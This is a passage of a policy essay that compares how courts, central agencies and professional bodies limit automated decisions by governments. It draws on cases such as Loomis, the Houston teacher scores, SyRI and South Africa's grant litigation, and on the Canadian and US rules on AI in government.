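A judge can't indefinitely ignore a properly brought claim, whereas the Australian parliament can leave Kate Chaney's bill on automated decisions untouched for as long as it likes. If a benefits agency refuses a claimant by machine, she can get a ruling without first persuading a political party or a minister. The judge must hear her side and give reasons, which a higher court can check. The judge also gains nothing from shortening the agency's queue, while the ministers and managers who set limits on automation often want the automated system themselves.

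Judges in most countries are not elected, so their authority in judicial review rests mainly on the statute or constitution they enforce. That justification is strong when a statute plainly requires an official to decide. It is weaker when the text offers only a phrase such as "due process" or "reasonable", because the judge then supplies much of the content.

Under Fuller's test, a court is suited to hear a complaint that one refusal letter gave no reasons, but not to choose an error rate for the whole caseload. An agency could wrongly refuse a claimant under either of two thresholds, so her case provides almost no evidence about which threshold is better.

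### Two secret scores

Within a year of each other, two American courts reached different results on similar complaints from people who had lost something important partly because of a score whose formula a company kept secret.

Wisconsin accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. The background report for the sentencing judge included his scores from COMPAS, a risk-assessment tool that uses a defendant's criminal file and an interview to rate three risks from one to ten: misconduct before trial, reoffending in general and violent reoffending. Loomis scored as high risk on all three. The report contained a warning that the scores were not meant to determine whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. The judge still cited them, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record on supervision,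 when ruling out probation.

Loomis argued that this breached due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. He said that he could not check the accuracy of a secret formula, that the scores described groups rather than him, and that they took gender into account. In July 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three arguments and upheld the sentence. According to the opinion in FindLaw's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, judges may consider the scores but may not treat them as the deciding factor in whether an offender can safely stay in the community. Background reports must also warn judges about the tool's secrecy and possible bias, according to Midpage's *State v. Eric L. Loomis*.

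That limit is hard to enforce. The sentencing judge said he would have imposed the same sentence without the scores, but any judge can say so, and nobody can rerun the hearing to check. The court also left open whether the scores were accurate for Wisconsin defendants, noting that the state had not tested the software on its own population, as Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* reported.

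Houston's school district judged its teachers using secret scores from EVAAS, a system it licensed from the software company SAS. EVAAS compared the progress of each teacher's pupils in standardised tests with the state average, divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty, and sorted teachers into five ratings. Teachers who scored below −2 were rated "well below" average. From 2012 to 2014 pupils' performance made up half of a teacher's appraisal, and the district aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. The teachers' union sued in 2014 on behalf of nine teachers, according to Education Week (2017).

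In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District*, teachers challenged the district's use of EVAAS, a system from the software company SAS, to score their teaching. SAS would not show its algorithms to the teachers or the district, and the district never audited the scores. The teachers' expert could not reproduce the scores, despite having far more access than a teacher would get. In May 2017, Judge Stephen Smith of the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas let the procedural claim go forward, because teachers facing dismissal must get enough detail to show any error. He rejected the other claims, including the claim that the scores had no rational connection to good teaching. The district had to pass only a lenient constitutional test on that claim, so the court never decided whether EVAAS measured teaching well.

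The Houston scores also depended on one another, much as Fuller's paintings did. The district had told teachers that correcting one score would mean rerunning the whole analysis, which could change everyone else's scores. Fuller might have taken this as a reason for the court to stay out. The judge took it as evidence that the system was fragile, which he could do because he did not have to produce the correct scores himself.

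The parties settled in October 2017. The American Federation of Teachers, the national union, said the settlement effectively ended dismissals based on these scores, because the district had no contractor "willing or able" to meet the court's standards. So a ruling on procedure alone was enough to stop the practice.

The two courts disagreed less than their results suggest. Smith cited *Loomis* as a case in which the score did not determine the outcome, whereas Houston had sent some teachers letters that gave low scores as the reason for dismissal. An agency's lawyers could conclude that it is safest to keep the score and have an official add a second reason. The British rules on meaningful human involvement create a similar incentive.

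### Two schemes for whole populations

SyRI (System Risk Indication) was a Dutch system that linked tax, benefits, housing, debt and other records from separate public bodies to pick out people for fraud investigations. The state kept the risk model secret and had no duty to tell people it had analysed them. Civil rights groups and a trade union federation challenged the legislation behind it. On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague accepted that the state could use new technology against fraud, but held that the legislation breached the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, because people could not adequately check how the system worked and the safeguards were too weak. The court declared the legislation non-binding, and the government did not appeal. The court expressly left undecided whether a risk flag counts as an automated decision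 under the GDPR.

A South African court examined a scheme in much more detail. In May 2020 the government launched the Social Relief of Distress grant for adults without enough to live on. The grant is now R370 a month, and about 8 million people receive it. From April 2022 people could apply only online. SASSA, the agency that runs the grant, checked each applicant against government databases and asked banks how much money the person had received that month. If the two checks disagreed, SASSA relied on the bank's. It refused anyone whose account had received more than the limit, now R624, even if the money was a loan or belonged to a relative. People who appealed could not submit new evidence. Between March and April 2022 approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million, though the new rules had also cut the income limit.

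The Institute for Economic Justice and #PayTheGrants went to court in July 2023. On 23 January 2025, in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*, the High Court (Twala, 2025) held that the "fully automated" bank check was unfair and unreasonable and breached the constitutional rights to equality and social security. The court struck down the bank and database checks, required SASSA to accept applications at its offices, and allowed new evidence on appeal. It defined income as money that people regularly receive from work, business or investments. It gave the government four months to produce plans for paying approved applicants on time and for raising the grant and the income limit.

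Twala accepted that public money needs safeguards but did not say what should replace the checks. In Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), the legal scholar Mark Gaffley reads the case as a call for close monitoring of automated decisions, which he considers "not inherently unlawful".

The judgment also tests Fuller's line. Twala quoted a passage that urges judges to respect agencies' expertise on "policy-laden or polycentric issues", and he declined to choose an amount for the grant. Yet he declared the existing amount unconstitutional and ruled on the meaning of the word "income". The government said his definition could add up to R60 billion a year to the cost of the grant, for which it had budgeted R33.6 billion. Twala thought the estimate speculative, but if it was even half right, the ruling would have nearly doubled the budget.

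In March 2025 he gave the government leave to appeal, citing the case's "complexity and seriousness", according to GroundUp's *Treasury and SASSA granted leave to appeal ruling on SRD grant*. The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. Damons (2026), in *South Africa*, reported that counsel for SASSA told the judges there were about 15 million people on the system, and that replacing the automated process with a human one would bring "administrative paralysis". One judge asked why people too poor to buy a phone could not get help at SASSA's offices. The court reserved judgment and had not ruled by 25 November, according to Damons (2026), in *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*. The first ruling came four years and eight months after the grant's launch, and the appeal has added almost two more years.

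### Recommendations that an official signs

Britain's Article 22C safeguards do not cover a refusal that an official has seriously considered. Huq argues that the claimant can still rely on a duty to inquire, which comes from a 1976 House of Lords decision about schools.

The newly elected council in Tameside had abandoned a plan to replace its grammar schools, so it had to select pupils for them before the next school year. The education secretary doubted it could do this in time, because teachers had threatened not to cooperate, and ordered it to carry out the abandoned plan. But he had not established whether the council could manage without the teachers. He lost in court, where Lord Diplock said a minister must ask the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it.

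Huq would apply the same duty to an official who signs a refusal that an AI system recommends. If the system materially influenced the decision, the agency should have examined the system's suitability and reliability as well as the claimant's file. Suppose the benefits agency had tested its system only on stable conditions, such as the loss of a limb, and then used it on a claimant whose illness comes and goes. Under Huq's argument, the claimant could say that nobody had a sufficient basis for trusting the recommendation in a case like hers.

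However, the duty to inquire is not very demanding. The High Court held in 2014 that an authority decides for itself how far to inquire, and that a court should step in only if no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough. A mediocre test report from the supplier might be sufficient. The Court of Appeal added in 2019 that the wider an authority's discretion, the more important it is to have the relevant information. This helps claimants when the legal test is loose, such as "substantially limits". Paul Craig, a scholar of administrative law, doubts that the usual standard is enough and suggests closer review where AI puts fundamental rights at risk. Huq thinks the usual standard is adequate, because the more an official relies on a system, the more irrational it is to know nothing about its reliability.

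Philip Sales, a judge of the UK Supreme Court, gives a broader account of how the law might adapt in *The application of public law values and principles in automated governance* (2025). English public law developed to control individual officials who could explain their decisions to a court. Judges have already extended it to large bureaucracies, which gives Sales some hope, though he thinks automation presents harder problems. He separates values, such as fairness and accountability, from the principles that turn them into tests a court can apply. Those tests include whether the body had the legal power to make the decision, whether the procedure was fair and whether the result was rational. He expects the values to stay much the same while the methods of protecting them evolve. Because Britain has no general statute on AI, he also expects judicial review to fill gaps between the existing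 rules.

Two Court of Appeal decisions from 2020 show how this can work. The first concerned Universal Credit, which falls as a claimant's wages rise. To make the calculation easy to automate, the regulations counted whatever wages arrived in each monthly period. Claimants who were paid early because payday fell on a weekend could therefore appear to have earned two months' wages in one, and they lost benefit. The government argued that it needed a simple calculation for millions of claims, but the court held the result irrational.

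The other case concerned live facial recognition by South Wales Police. The court held that the rules left officers too much discretion over whom to look for and where. It also held that the force had breached its equality duty by failing to find out whether the software was unacceptably biased. The second holding is close to Huq's argument, since the police broke the law by not knowing enough about their own system. The court could reach it without setting an acceptable error rate.

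### What reaches a judge

Under threshold B, the benefits agency refuses 42,000 people a year, 3,600 of them wrongly. If 50 of those 3,600 go to court and all win, the agency has to reconsider 50 claims, and the other 3,550 people get nothing unless they sue too or the agency changes its rule. A judge who has seen only these 50 wrongful refusals also cannot tell whether the agency gets one refusal in twelve wrong or nine in ten.

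Organisations can partly make up for this, as they did in Houston, The Hague and Pretoria. The South African applicants filed affidavits from 79 people, according to the Institute for Economic Justice. They also cited research suggesting that outdated data led the system to reject 4.5 million of 13 million eligible people. At the appeal, they pointed to a database error rate of 33% and the rejection of 99% of appeals (Roberts, 2026, *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*). A court can consider the whole caseload if somebody has gathered the figures, but that depends on well-resourced groups taking an interest.

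The agency holds most of the evidence. In The Hague, the state had not disclosed its risk model, so the court could not verify the state's description of SyRI and counted this against the legislation. In Wisconsin, Loomis lost his case despite similar secrecy. English public bodies have a duty of candour, which requires them to give the court all relevant material, but Sales warns that officials may be unable to explain what an opaque system did. Cobbe and colleagues add that the fault often lies outside the model, for instance in a poor assumption about what the system was for. Staff may never have written such things down because it did not occur to them that anyone would ask. The duty of candour does not help if the records were never made, so courts need a legislature or regulator to require them beforehand.

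Rulings also arrive late.

| System | Start | Ruling | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS in Wisconsin | Chosen for statewide use in 2012 | July 2016 | About 4 years |
| Houston's teacher scores | 2011–12 school year | May 2017 | More than 5 years |
| SyRI | Legislation in force January 2014 | February 2020 | 6 years |
| South African grant | May 2020 | January 2025 | 4 years 8 months |

Houston had already ended its contract with SAS by the time the judge ruled. The South African applicants sued 38 months after the launch, partly because the rules kept changing, and got their judgment 18 months later. If the benefits agency wrongly refused 500 people a month, the same 56-month wait would mean 28,000 wrongful refusals, though the court was responsible for only part of that wait.

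Courts can also act much faster. In June 2020, a month after the grant began, a court struck down its exclusion of asylum seekers. Two years later a civil society organisation, the Black Sash, challenged the cut in the income limit to R350. The parties settled, the court made their agreement an order, and by August 2022 the limit was R624. So litigation did change a threshold, the kind of question that fails Fuller's test, though the parties bargained over the figure, which is one of the methods Fuller thought suited to such problems.

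### Better procedure, and what follows from it

The courts in these cases mostly objected to how a system worked, and seldom to a machine making the decision. A successor to SyRI with a published model and stronger safeguards might survive a challenge. The South African bank check failed largely because it treated every deposit as income, and a better system could ask the applicant where the money came from. Language models make good procedure easier to provide, so an agency that loses in court may be able to comply and automate more than before. Courts will therefore disappoint people who think a machine should never refuse a disabled claimant, unless a statute or constitution supports them. This is a weaker criticism of courts if that question belongs to a legislature.

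Defenders of courts reply that judges can adjust the law as systems change. The *Loomis* court said that its concerns might ease as tools improved and that the justice system must keep up with the research. Judges can adapt a precedent to new facts in the next case, whereas a statutory duty of human review stays the same until the legislature amends it. Sales adds that a judgment can also guide future schemes, because government lawyers read it when they plan schemes that no court has seen. But this requires enough authoritative rulings. The Houston decision came from a trial court, so it binds no other judge, and the settlement ended any chance of an appeal. In Britain, Sales notes, much data protection litigation goes to a tribunal that cannot set binding precedent.

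A case can also make other institutions act. Twala quoted an earlier judgment about free water in Johannesburg, in which the Constitutional Court welcomed the city's having kept revising its policy while defending it in court. Having to justify the policy had exposed its flaws. The Dutch government gave up SyRI after one trial court ruling.

The South African appeal has had the opposite effect so far. The government obtained leave to appeal before the four months for its plans were up, and SASSA was still defending online-only applications in August 2026. The social development department has finished a permanent income support policy that would replace the grant, but the deputy minister told parliament in November that the Treasury had insisted on waiting for the appeal judgment before taking the policy further. The Treasury also doubts that the country can afford the policy in the long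 term, so the pending case gives it a reason to delay. If the government loses, the department will have to revise the policy before it goes to Cabinet.

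## The case for and against agencies

An agency can change an automated system's threshold within days of finding that the system refuses the wrong people, without waiting for a claimant to sue or a legislature to find time. This is one reason Scherer would leave the details of AI regulation to agencies. But an agency that deploys a system benefits from the shorter queue and smaller payroll it brings, while a central agency that sets limits for many others benefits much less from any one system.

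Michigan's unemployment agency stood to gain a lot from automating. In October 2013 it began using MiDAS, a system that searched claimants' records for discrepancies and issued fraud accusations that nobody at the agency checked. Officials had expected it to replace 400 staff, a third of the workforce. Calo and Citron report that fines for alleged fraud rose from $3 million to $69 million in the first year. The agency later reviewed its fraud cases and reversed 64% of them. Officials could have overlooked the errors without being dishonest, because people tend to look less hard for errors that bring in money.

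The two roles also suit different kinds of knowledge. Staff at a deploying agency know the programme, the case law and the files, so they are best placed to measure how often a system errs on, say, illnesses that come and go, but few of them can judge an AI system. A central rule-maker can hire one team of specialists for the whole government and notice recurring faults because it sees many systems, but it probably won't know how tribunals have interpreted "substantially limits". Both would need to ask claimants to learn much about their lives.

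Deploying agencies also vary in what they can manage alone. *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026) found that some chief AI officers in US agencies are career officials with their own staff, while others hold the post temporarily or alongside unrelated work. The agency that supervises people on probation and parole in Washington, DC, was still developing its procedures. Because a small agency like this one can make decisions that affect someone's liberty, it may need a central rule-maker's help more than a large agency does.

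### Canada's directive

Canada's central rule-maker is the Treasury Board, a committee of Cabinet, together with the Secretariat that works for it. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers any system that makes an administrative decision about a client or a related assessment. It therefore applies to a system that only recommends a refusal, whereas Britain's Article 22C safeguards stop once an official is meaningfully involved. It took effect in April 2019, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, and applies to systems that departments developed or bought after April 2020. The 2023 version works as follows:

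1. Before launch, the senior manager responsible for the programme completes and publishes an Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk and 41 about steps to reduce it.
2. The score puts the system at one of four levels. Level I decisions have little or no impact, and any effects are usually brief and reversible. Level II effects are moderate and likely to be reversible and short-term. Level III effects are high, ongoing and sometimes difficult to reverse. Level IV effects are very high and often irreversible.
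3. At levels I and II, the system may decide alone. At levels III and IV, there must be set points at which people intervene, and a person must make the final decision. Duties to notify clients, explain refusals, train staff and obtain expert review also increase with the level.
4. Levels I and II need no special approval. The deputy head, the department's most senior civil servant, must approve a level III system, and the Treasury Board must approve a level IV system.
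5. After launch, the department monitors the results, and it updates the assessment if the system's function or scope changes.

Suppose the benefits agency wants its system to refuse claims without an official. A wrongly refused claimant goes without income month after month, which fits level III, so an official would have to make every refusal. But the agency could argue that a successful appeal restores the money, which seems closer to level II. At level II, the system could refuse all 42,000 claims below threshold B on its own.

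The manager who answers the questionnaire also runs the programme and has to manage its queue. The main checks are that the answers become public and that, from level II upwards, at least one expert reviews the system. The expert can be an academic, but can also be a specialist contractor or an official from another part of government. Even at level III, approval comes from inside the same department. So below level IV, each deploying agency applies the central rule-maker's rules to itself.

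The requirement that a human make the final decision also has the weakness Green found in similar laws. The directive requires staff training but sets no minimum time for an official to spend on a file.

One strength is that the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat must review the directive every two years, so someone is responsible for noticing when it is out of date. The Secretariat issued revised versions in 2021 and 2023. Its *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making* includes a timetable for a fourth review, with publication planned for late spring 2025.

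### The American memoranda

In the United States, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) is the central rule-maker. President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, and 150 days later, on 28 March 2024, OMB issued a memorandum, M-24-10, under the title *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*. It set minimum practices for AI that affected people's rights or safety. Agencies had to assess the AI's impact, test and monitor it, and tell the public about it in plain language. If it affected rights, they also had to look for discrimination and reduce it, and offer people a way to opt out. The deadline for compliance was 1 December 2024, according to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*.

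President Trump revoked Biden's order on taking office and signed his own on 23 January 2025. On 3 April, OMB replaced the memorandum, whose minimum practices had been compulsory for about four months.

The replacement, M-25-21, is OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). It has a single category of "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects. Systems that decide on benefits are presumed to be high-impact. Agencies must follow seven minimum practices: test a system before launch, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators, provide suitable human oversight, offer a timely human review and an appeal where appropriate, and let users and the public give feedback.

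Much of this continues earlier practices. Langevin notes that the specific duty to notify the public and the right to opt out no longer apply. The explicit duty to find and reduce discrimination is also gone, although the impact assessment must still describe any planned measures against unlawful discrimination.

| | Canada's directive (2023 version) | US memorandum M-25-21 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Any that make an administrative decision or a related assessment | AI whose output is a principal basis for a significant decision |
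| Who makes the final decision | A person, at levels III and IV | No fixed rule, but human oversight must be "suitable" |
| Who approves the system | Deputy head at level III, Treasury Board at level IV | An official in the deploying agency accepts the risk |
| Notice to people affected | From level II | No general duty |
| Exceptions | Test systems and certain independent offices | Limited pilots, national security systems, and waivers from the agency's chief AI officer |

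Under M-25-21, the benefits agency could let its system refuse claims on its own if the agency judged its own oversight suitable and offered human review afterwards. OMB encourages agencies to let the official accountable for a programme's results accept the system's risks. A reviewer must comment first, but the reviewer can be a colleague who did not work on the system.

Waivers give the deploying agency more freedom. Its chief AI officer may waive a minimum practice for a particular system after finding in writing that the practice would increase overall risk or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must recertify the waiver each year, report it to OMB within 30 days and, where the law allows, publish a summary. Langevin considers this test more permissive than the earlier one. Brookings describes the waiver process as the earlier one with an explicit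 duty of public disclosure added, which would make it somewhat stricter.

The Department of Homeland Security has gone further in its own rules. According to FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (2026), a directive that took effect in September 2026 lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of its requirements, including its bans on uses such as improper large-scale tracking of individuals. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told FedScoop: "A rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule." He objected that the waivers need no review by the privacy or civil rights offices and have no expiry date. A waiver must still be consistent with the law and with government-wide policy, so the duties in M-25-21 should limit it where they apply, but the department's stricter bans depend on one of its own officials.

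### Speed and compliance

OMB was much faster than the European Union has been with its AI Act. But it still took 13 months from Biden's order to the compliance deadline, and the safeguards then lasted only four months in their original form. By the benefits agency's figures, a directive that lasted four months would prevent 800 wrongful refusals, and the slower but stronger statute would prevent more than that within three months of taking effect.

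The new memorandum kept many of the old safeguards but gave agencies another 365 days to document them, moving the deadline from December 2024 to April 2026. Canada's directive has lasted longer, but the same party was in office when the Treasury Board issued it and when the board later revised it in 2021 and 2023, so those revisions are weak evidence of how it would fare under a new government.

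The ease of changing agency rules also has advantages. In December 2025, OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* added contract terms for language models without reopening M-25-21. The terms lapse after two years unless OMB's director decides otherwise. An agency or minister can correct a poor rule before a legislature debates it, but can remove a good rule just as easily.

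Agencies often do not comply with the rules in force. Langevin cites a 2023 study that could verify fewer than 40% of the actions that federal AI policies required. The study also found that nearly half of agencies had not published an inventory of their AI uses, even though they were evidently using machine learning. Brookings found gaps in what agencies reported about their safeguards in 2025, which suggest the same problem. Some agencies may have had the safeguards and failed to record them, but a central rule-maker that relies on these reports can't tell which ones did.

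In memorandum M-25-21, OMB tells agencies to stop using a high-impact system that does not comply, but each agency largely judges its own compliance. The memorandum also creates no rights for the public, so a claimant who received no human review could rely on a statute or the Constitution in court, but not on the memorandum.

### Whether automating undercuts an agency's authority

An agency that follows every directive still faces an objection to its having the power at all. Calo and Citron make the argument in roughly these steps:

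1. The US Constitution gives the power to make laws to Congress. Agencies hold delegated power because Congress cannot manage a complex, changing society alone.
2. Agencies are suited to this power because they are expert and can adapt to new conditions and unusual cases. Courts often give the same reasons when they defer to agencies.
3. Agencies that automate often give up both qualities, because officials do not understand the software and cannot adjust its results.
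4. The more agencies automate in this way, the weaker the case for giving them the power.

If all Congress wanted was software, Calo and Citron add, it could hire the supplier itself.

Their clearest evidence for the third step comes from Arkansas. Until 2016, nurses interviewed disabled people and decided how many hours of home care the state would fund, up to 56 a week. The state's Department of Human Services then used an algorithm to sort people into tiers. The algorithm reduced an amputee's care because he had no "foot problems". People could not move to another tier even if their needs changed. In court, officials admitted that they did not know how the system worked, and the agency and its partners conceded that they had often lacked the expertise to find the errors.

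Calo and Citron accept that the systems people challenge in court may be the worst ones, though many other bad systems may never reach a judge. They also accept that officials could become experts in the systems they use. Their third step therefore describes common practice, which could change. Language models already weaken part of that step by restoring some adaptability, because an agency can rewrite a model's instructions in a day and a model can respond to circumstances no designer foresaw. Expertise is harder to keep, since an agency that has let most of its officials go will have few people who can recognise a bad refusal.

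The second step is also open to question. A legislature delegates 100,000 disability claims a year partly because its members could not read them all, and that reason still applies when the agency automates its decisions. The argument is stronger when the legislature trusted the agency's experience and so left it a judgement, such as what "substantially limits" should mean.

Cary Coglianese, an American scholar of administrative law, thinks existing law can accommodate automated decisions. An inspector who fines a company for storing food too warm must be able to show that the thermometer is accurate, but need not explain exactly how it works. Similarly, an agency could justify automated decisions by stating the system's purpose, describing in general terms how it works and showing through tests that it decides at least as well as officials do. Courts already defer to agencies on technical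 predictions. Coglianese also thinks automation can make agencies more accountable, because designers have to specify the system's goal precisely and the system has no private interests.

When Congress delegates power, it must give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. Cary Coglianese and David Lehr argued in a 2017 article that a machine-learning system always has such a principle in the goal its designers set. Calo and Citron doubt that a quantity for software to maximise resembles a principle for guiding officials. They also object that Coglianese and Lehr apply a legal test designed for delegation to people without asking whether the reasons for allowing delegation still hold when the delegate is a machine.

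Both sides could be right, because a lawful system can still weaken the reasons for trusting the agency that runs it. The thermometer comparison works better for some decisions than for others. An agency can check one thermometer against another, but the usual check on a judgment that an illness "substantially limits" someone's life is another person's reading of the same words. Coglianese also thinks that even a well-run automated government could lack empathy, and that the law should give people chances to speak to a human who listens.

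### Who interprets the statute

Under *Chevron*, a 1984 decision, American judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in June 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. They may give weight to an agency's reasoning if they find it persuasive, but may not defer just because the text is unclear.

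Suppose a US benefits statute says that the agency "shall determine" whether a claimant qualifies. Whether a system can "determine" anything without an official is a question about what the statute means, so a court would answer it without deferring to the agency. But if Congress has left the agency to choose between thresholds A and B, a court asks whether the agency stayed within its powers and reasoned sensibly. *Loper Bright* therefore reduces agencies' say over whether the law lets them automate, but leaves them much of their say over error rates.

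It also makes the reasons for an interpretation more important. An agency might persuade a judge with a careful account of how it has read "substantially limits" over the years. If a new version of a model applies the words more strictly and nobody at the agency has noticed, the agency cannot give such an account.

### Who controls the rule-maker

A legislature could try to separate the central rule-maker from the deploying agencies by making the rule-maker independent of the executive. This became much harder in the United States on 29 June 2026, when the Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter*, by six votes to three, that Congress may not stop the President from dismissing members of the Federal Trade Commission without cause. The Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had upheld protection from such dismissal. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, it upheld protection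 for the governors of the Federal Reserve because of the central bank's distinct history.

DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026) concludes that the President can now dismiss the heads of most independent regulators at will. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) says that dozens of commissions have very likely lost their removal protections, but that courts still have to settle several questions. The President could probably also dismiss at will the heads of a new commission with power to make binding rules on automated decisions.

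The rule-maker and the agencies it limits would then answer to the same President, who could replace commissioners whose rules hindered an agency. Supporters of the ruling can reply that voters know whom to blame. In dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote that the decision unsettled more than a century of law and practice.

The Congressional Research Service points out that the Court has never questioned general procedural rules for agencies, so Congress could still require a public consultation before an agency changes a threshold. No President could cancel that requirement by memorandum. Congress could also require more than a bare majority for a commission's decisions, so that at least one member from the minority party had to agree, although that could slow the commission down or deadlock it. Taking back power that Congress has already delegated is harder. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who joined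 the majority, noted that a President would probably veto such a law, so Congress would need enough votes to override.

Parliamentary systems such as Canada's, Britain's and Australia's have no separately elected president with a constitutional claim to control every regulator, so a statute can protect a regulator's head from dismissal. Canada's Auditor General and Privacy Commissioner, for example, report to Parliament, and the directive on automated decisions applies to their offices only if they agree.

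But a government with a majority can usually repeal the law protecting a regulator by an ordinary vote, with no presidential veto to overcome. Canada's Treasury Board is also less separate from the agencies that deploy automation than it looks, because its members sit in Cabinet with the ministers whose departments want to automate.

Canadian courts also defer more to agencies on questions of law than American courts now do. Since the Supreme Court of Canada decided *Vavilov* in 2019, Canadian judges have generally asked whether an agency's reading of its own statute is reasonable, while British judges usually decide the meaning for themselves. If the benefits agency were Canadian, it might therefore persuade a court that "determine" covers a decision by machine. At level III, the directive would still require an official to make the final decision, unless the Treasury Board changed the directive.

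## The case for and against professional bodies

At level III of Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, an official makes the final decision, but she answers to managers who want the backlog cleared. If she is a doctor, she also answers to a medical council, which those managers do not control and which can discipline her for signing an assessment she never made. The council's standards also stay in force when the government changes, whereas a new American president replaced the federal rules on AI within months of taking office.

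The case for letting professional bodies set the limits is that the people who know the work and answer for it should decide which parts of it a machine may do. Doctors, judges, social workers and teachers know things that no legislature could write into an Act, such as when a patient is playing down his pain. They also put their names to their judgments and can lose their careers over them.

### Knowledge that statutes leave out

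A claimant may write that he can walk to the shops, then grip the furniture as he crosses the consulting room. A doctor notices this, but no form covers it. A medical council that wants to protect such knowledge must still put its standard into words, so it faces much the same difficulty as the legislature. Its task is easier only because it can tell doctors to examine the claimant without listing everything they should look for.

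A model trained on thousands of old assessments can learn patterns that no doctor has put into words. It cannot learn from details that nobody recorded, such as a claimant gripping the furniture, unless someone notes them or films the examination. Tests, rather than doctors' confidence in their own observation, can show how much this matters for a given benefit.

Professionals also disagree. *Refugee Roulette* (2007), by the law professors Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag, compared judges in the same American immigration courts. In Miami, one judge granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants and another to 88%. The merits of the cases can hardly explain so wide a gap, because courts do not assign cases to judges on that basis. Some of what looks like practical knowledge in the judges' decisions is probably temperament.

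Professional expertise also does not guarantee an understanding of AI. The American Bar Association (ABA), the largest association of American lawyers, called itself "uniquely positioned" to assess AI's opportunities and challenges, according to ABA Journal's *ABA task force assesses AI's 'opportunities and challenges' in new report*. Yet the same report listed law firms' lack of technical knowledge and the erosion of junior lawyers' skills among its main worries, according to Law360's *ABA Flags AI Fears* (2025). The loss of skills is a particular problem for the case for professional bodies, because if junior doctors or lawyers stop making a judgment themselves, in twenty years their profession may no longer have the knowledge that entitled it to set limits on automation.

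### Answering for a judgment

In *A Rule of Persons, Not Machines*, the law professor Pasquale (2019) imagines a camera that fines a motorist for running a red light and takes the money from his bank account, with no appeal. No official's bias affects the fine, but Pasquale objects that responsibility has only moved to the people who wrote the code. He wants a particular person to take responsibility for each such judgment and explain it. He is happy for a chatbot to issue a fishing licence, though, and notes that even enthusiasts for automation don't want robots handing down prison sentences. He thinks the difficult questions lie between those extremes, and a refusal of disability benefit surely belongs there.

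Part of Pasquale's argument is out of date. He wrote that code tends to remove the ambiguity and flexibility of legal language, whereas current models work in that language. His demand for a responsible person still holds because it does not depend on what machines can do, but it does not show that the person must belong to a profession. A legislature could make the head of the benefits agency responsible and require her to explain refusals in public.

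Professions also vary in how far their members answer for mistakes. In Britain and the United States, people generally cannot sue a judge over a ruling, and an error usually leads to an appeal, not discipline, though judges do have to give public reasons. A doctor can lose her licence, but regulators depend heavily on complaints, and a person making a claim to an agency may never learn which doctor signed the assessment.

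### What professions have told their members

In July 2024 the American Bar Association's ethics committee issued Formal Opinion 512, on lawyers' use of generative AI. Under the opinion, lawyers must understand a tool's abilities and limits well enough to use it competently, and must check its output to a degree that depends on the tool and the task. They need a client's informed consent before entering confidential information into a tool that learns from what users type. They may not rely on AI alone to advise clients, negotiate their claims or do other work that requires a lawyer's personal judgment. The opinion interprets model rules that each state may adopt or alter, so it is guidance and does not bind lawyers.

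The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license American doctors, had taken a similar position in April 2024. It said that doctors who follow an AI system's recommendation should be able to give a medical reason for doing so, and that following one without such a reason may fall below the standard of care, even if the patient recovers.

Both bodies held professionals responsible and left them free to use AI for almost any task. That establishes who takes the blame, but only partly establishes which judgments a profession may hand over, because a lawyer who reads a draft for ten minutes and adopts it can say that she used her own judgment. The benefits agency could get the same assurance from a doctor who glances at each refusal.

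The ABA has since moved further towards permission. In December 2025 its AI task force published a final report, which LawNext's *AI has moved from experiment to infrastructure for the legal profession* (2025) describes as a shift from asking whether lawyers should use AI to asking how. The task force discussed systems that carry out several tasks in sequence with growing autonomy. It suggested that courts may settle, case by case, many of the questions about who should pay when an AI-driven decision causes harm, so a professional body was itself looking to another institution for answers.

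State bars have kept their guidance fairly current. The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which its delegates approved on 31 October, include a guideline on systems that lawyers authorise to act. The State Bar of California replaced its 2023 guidance this year with *Generative AI Practical Guidance* (2026), which covers such systems at the request of the state's Supreme Court. Mohebbi and Brewer's *Request for Approval and Publication of Updated 2026 Practical Guidance* reports that the bar is also considering how to bring AI into its rules of professional conduct. Those rules bind lawyers, so changing them would matter more than issuing further guidance.

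### Judges writing rules for their own courts

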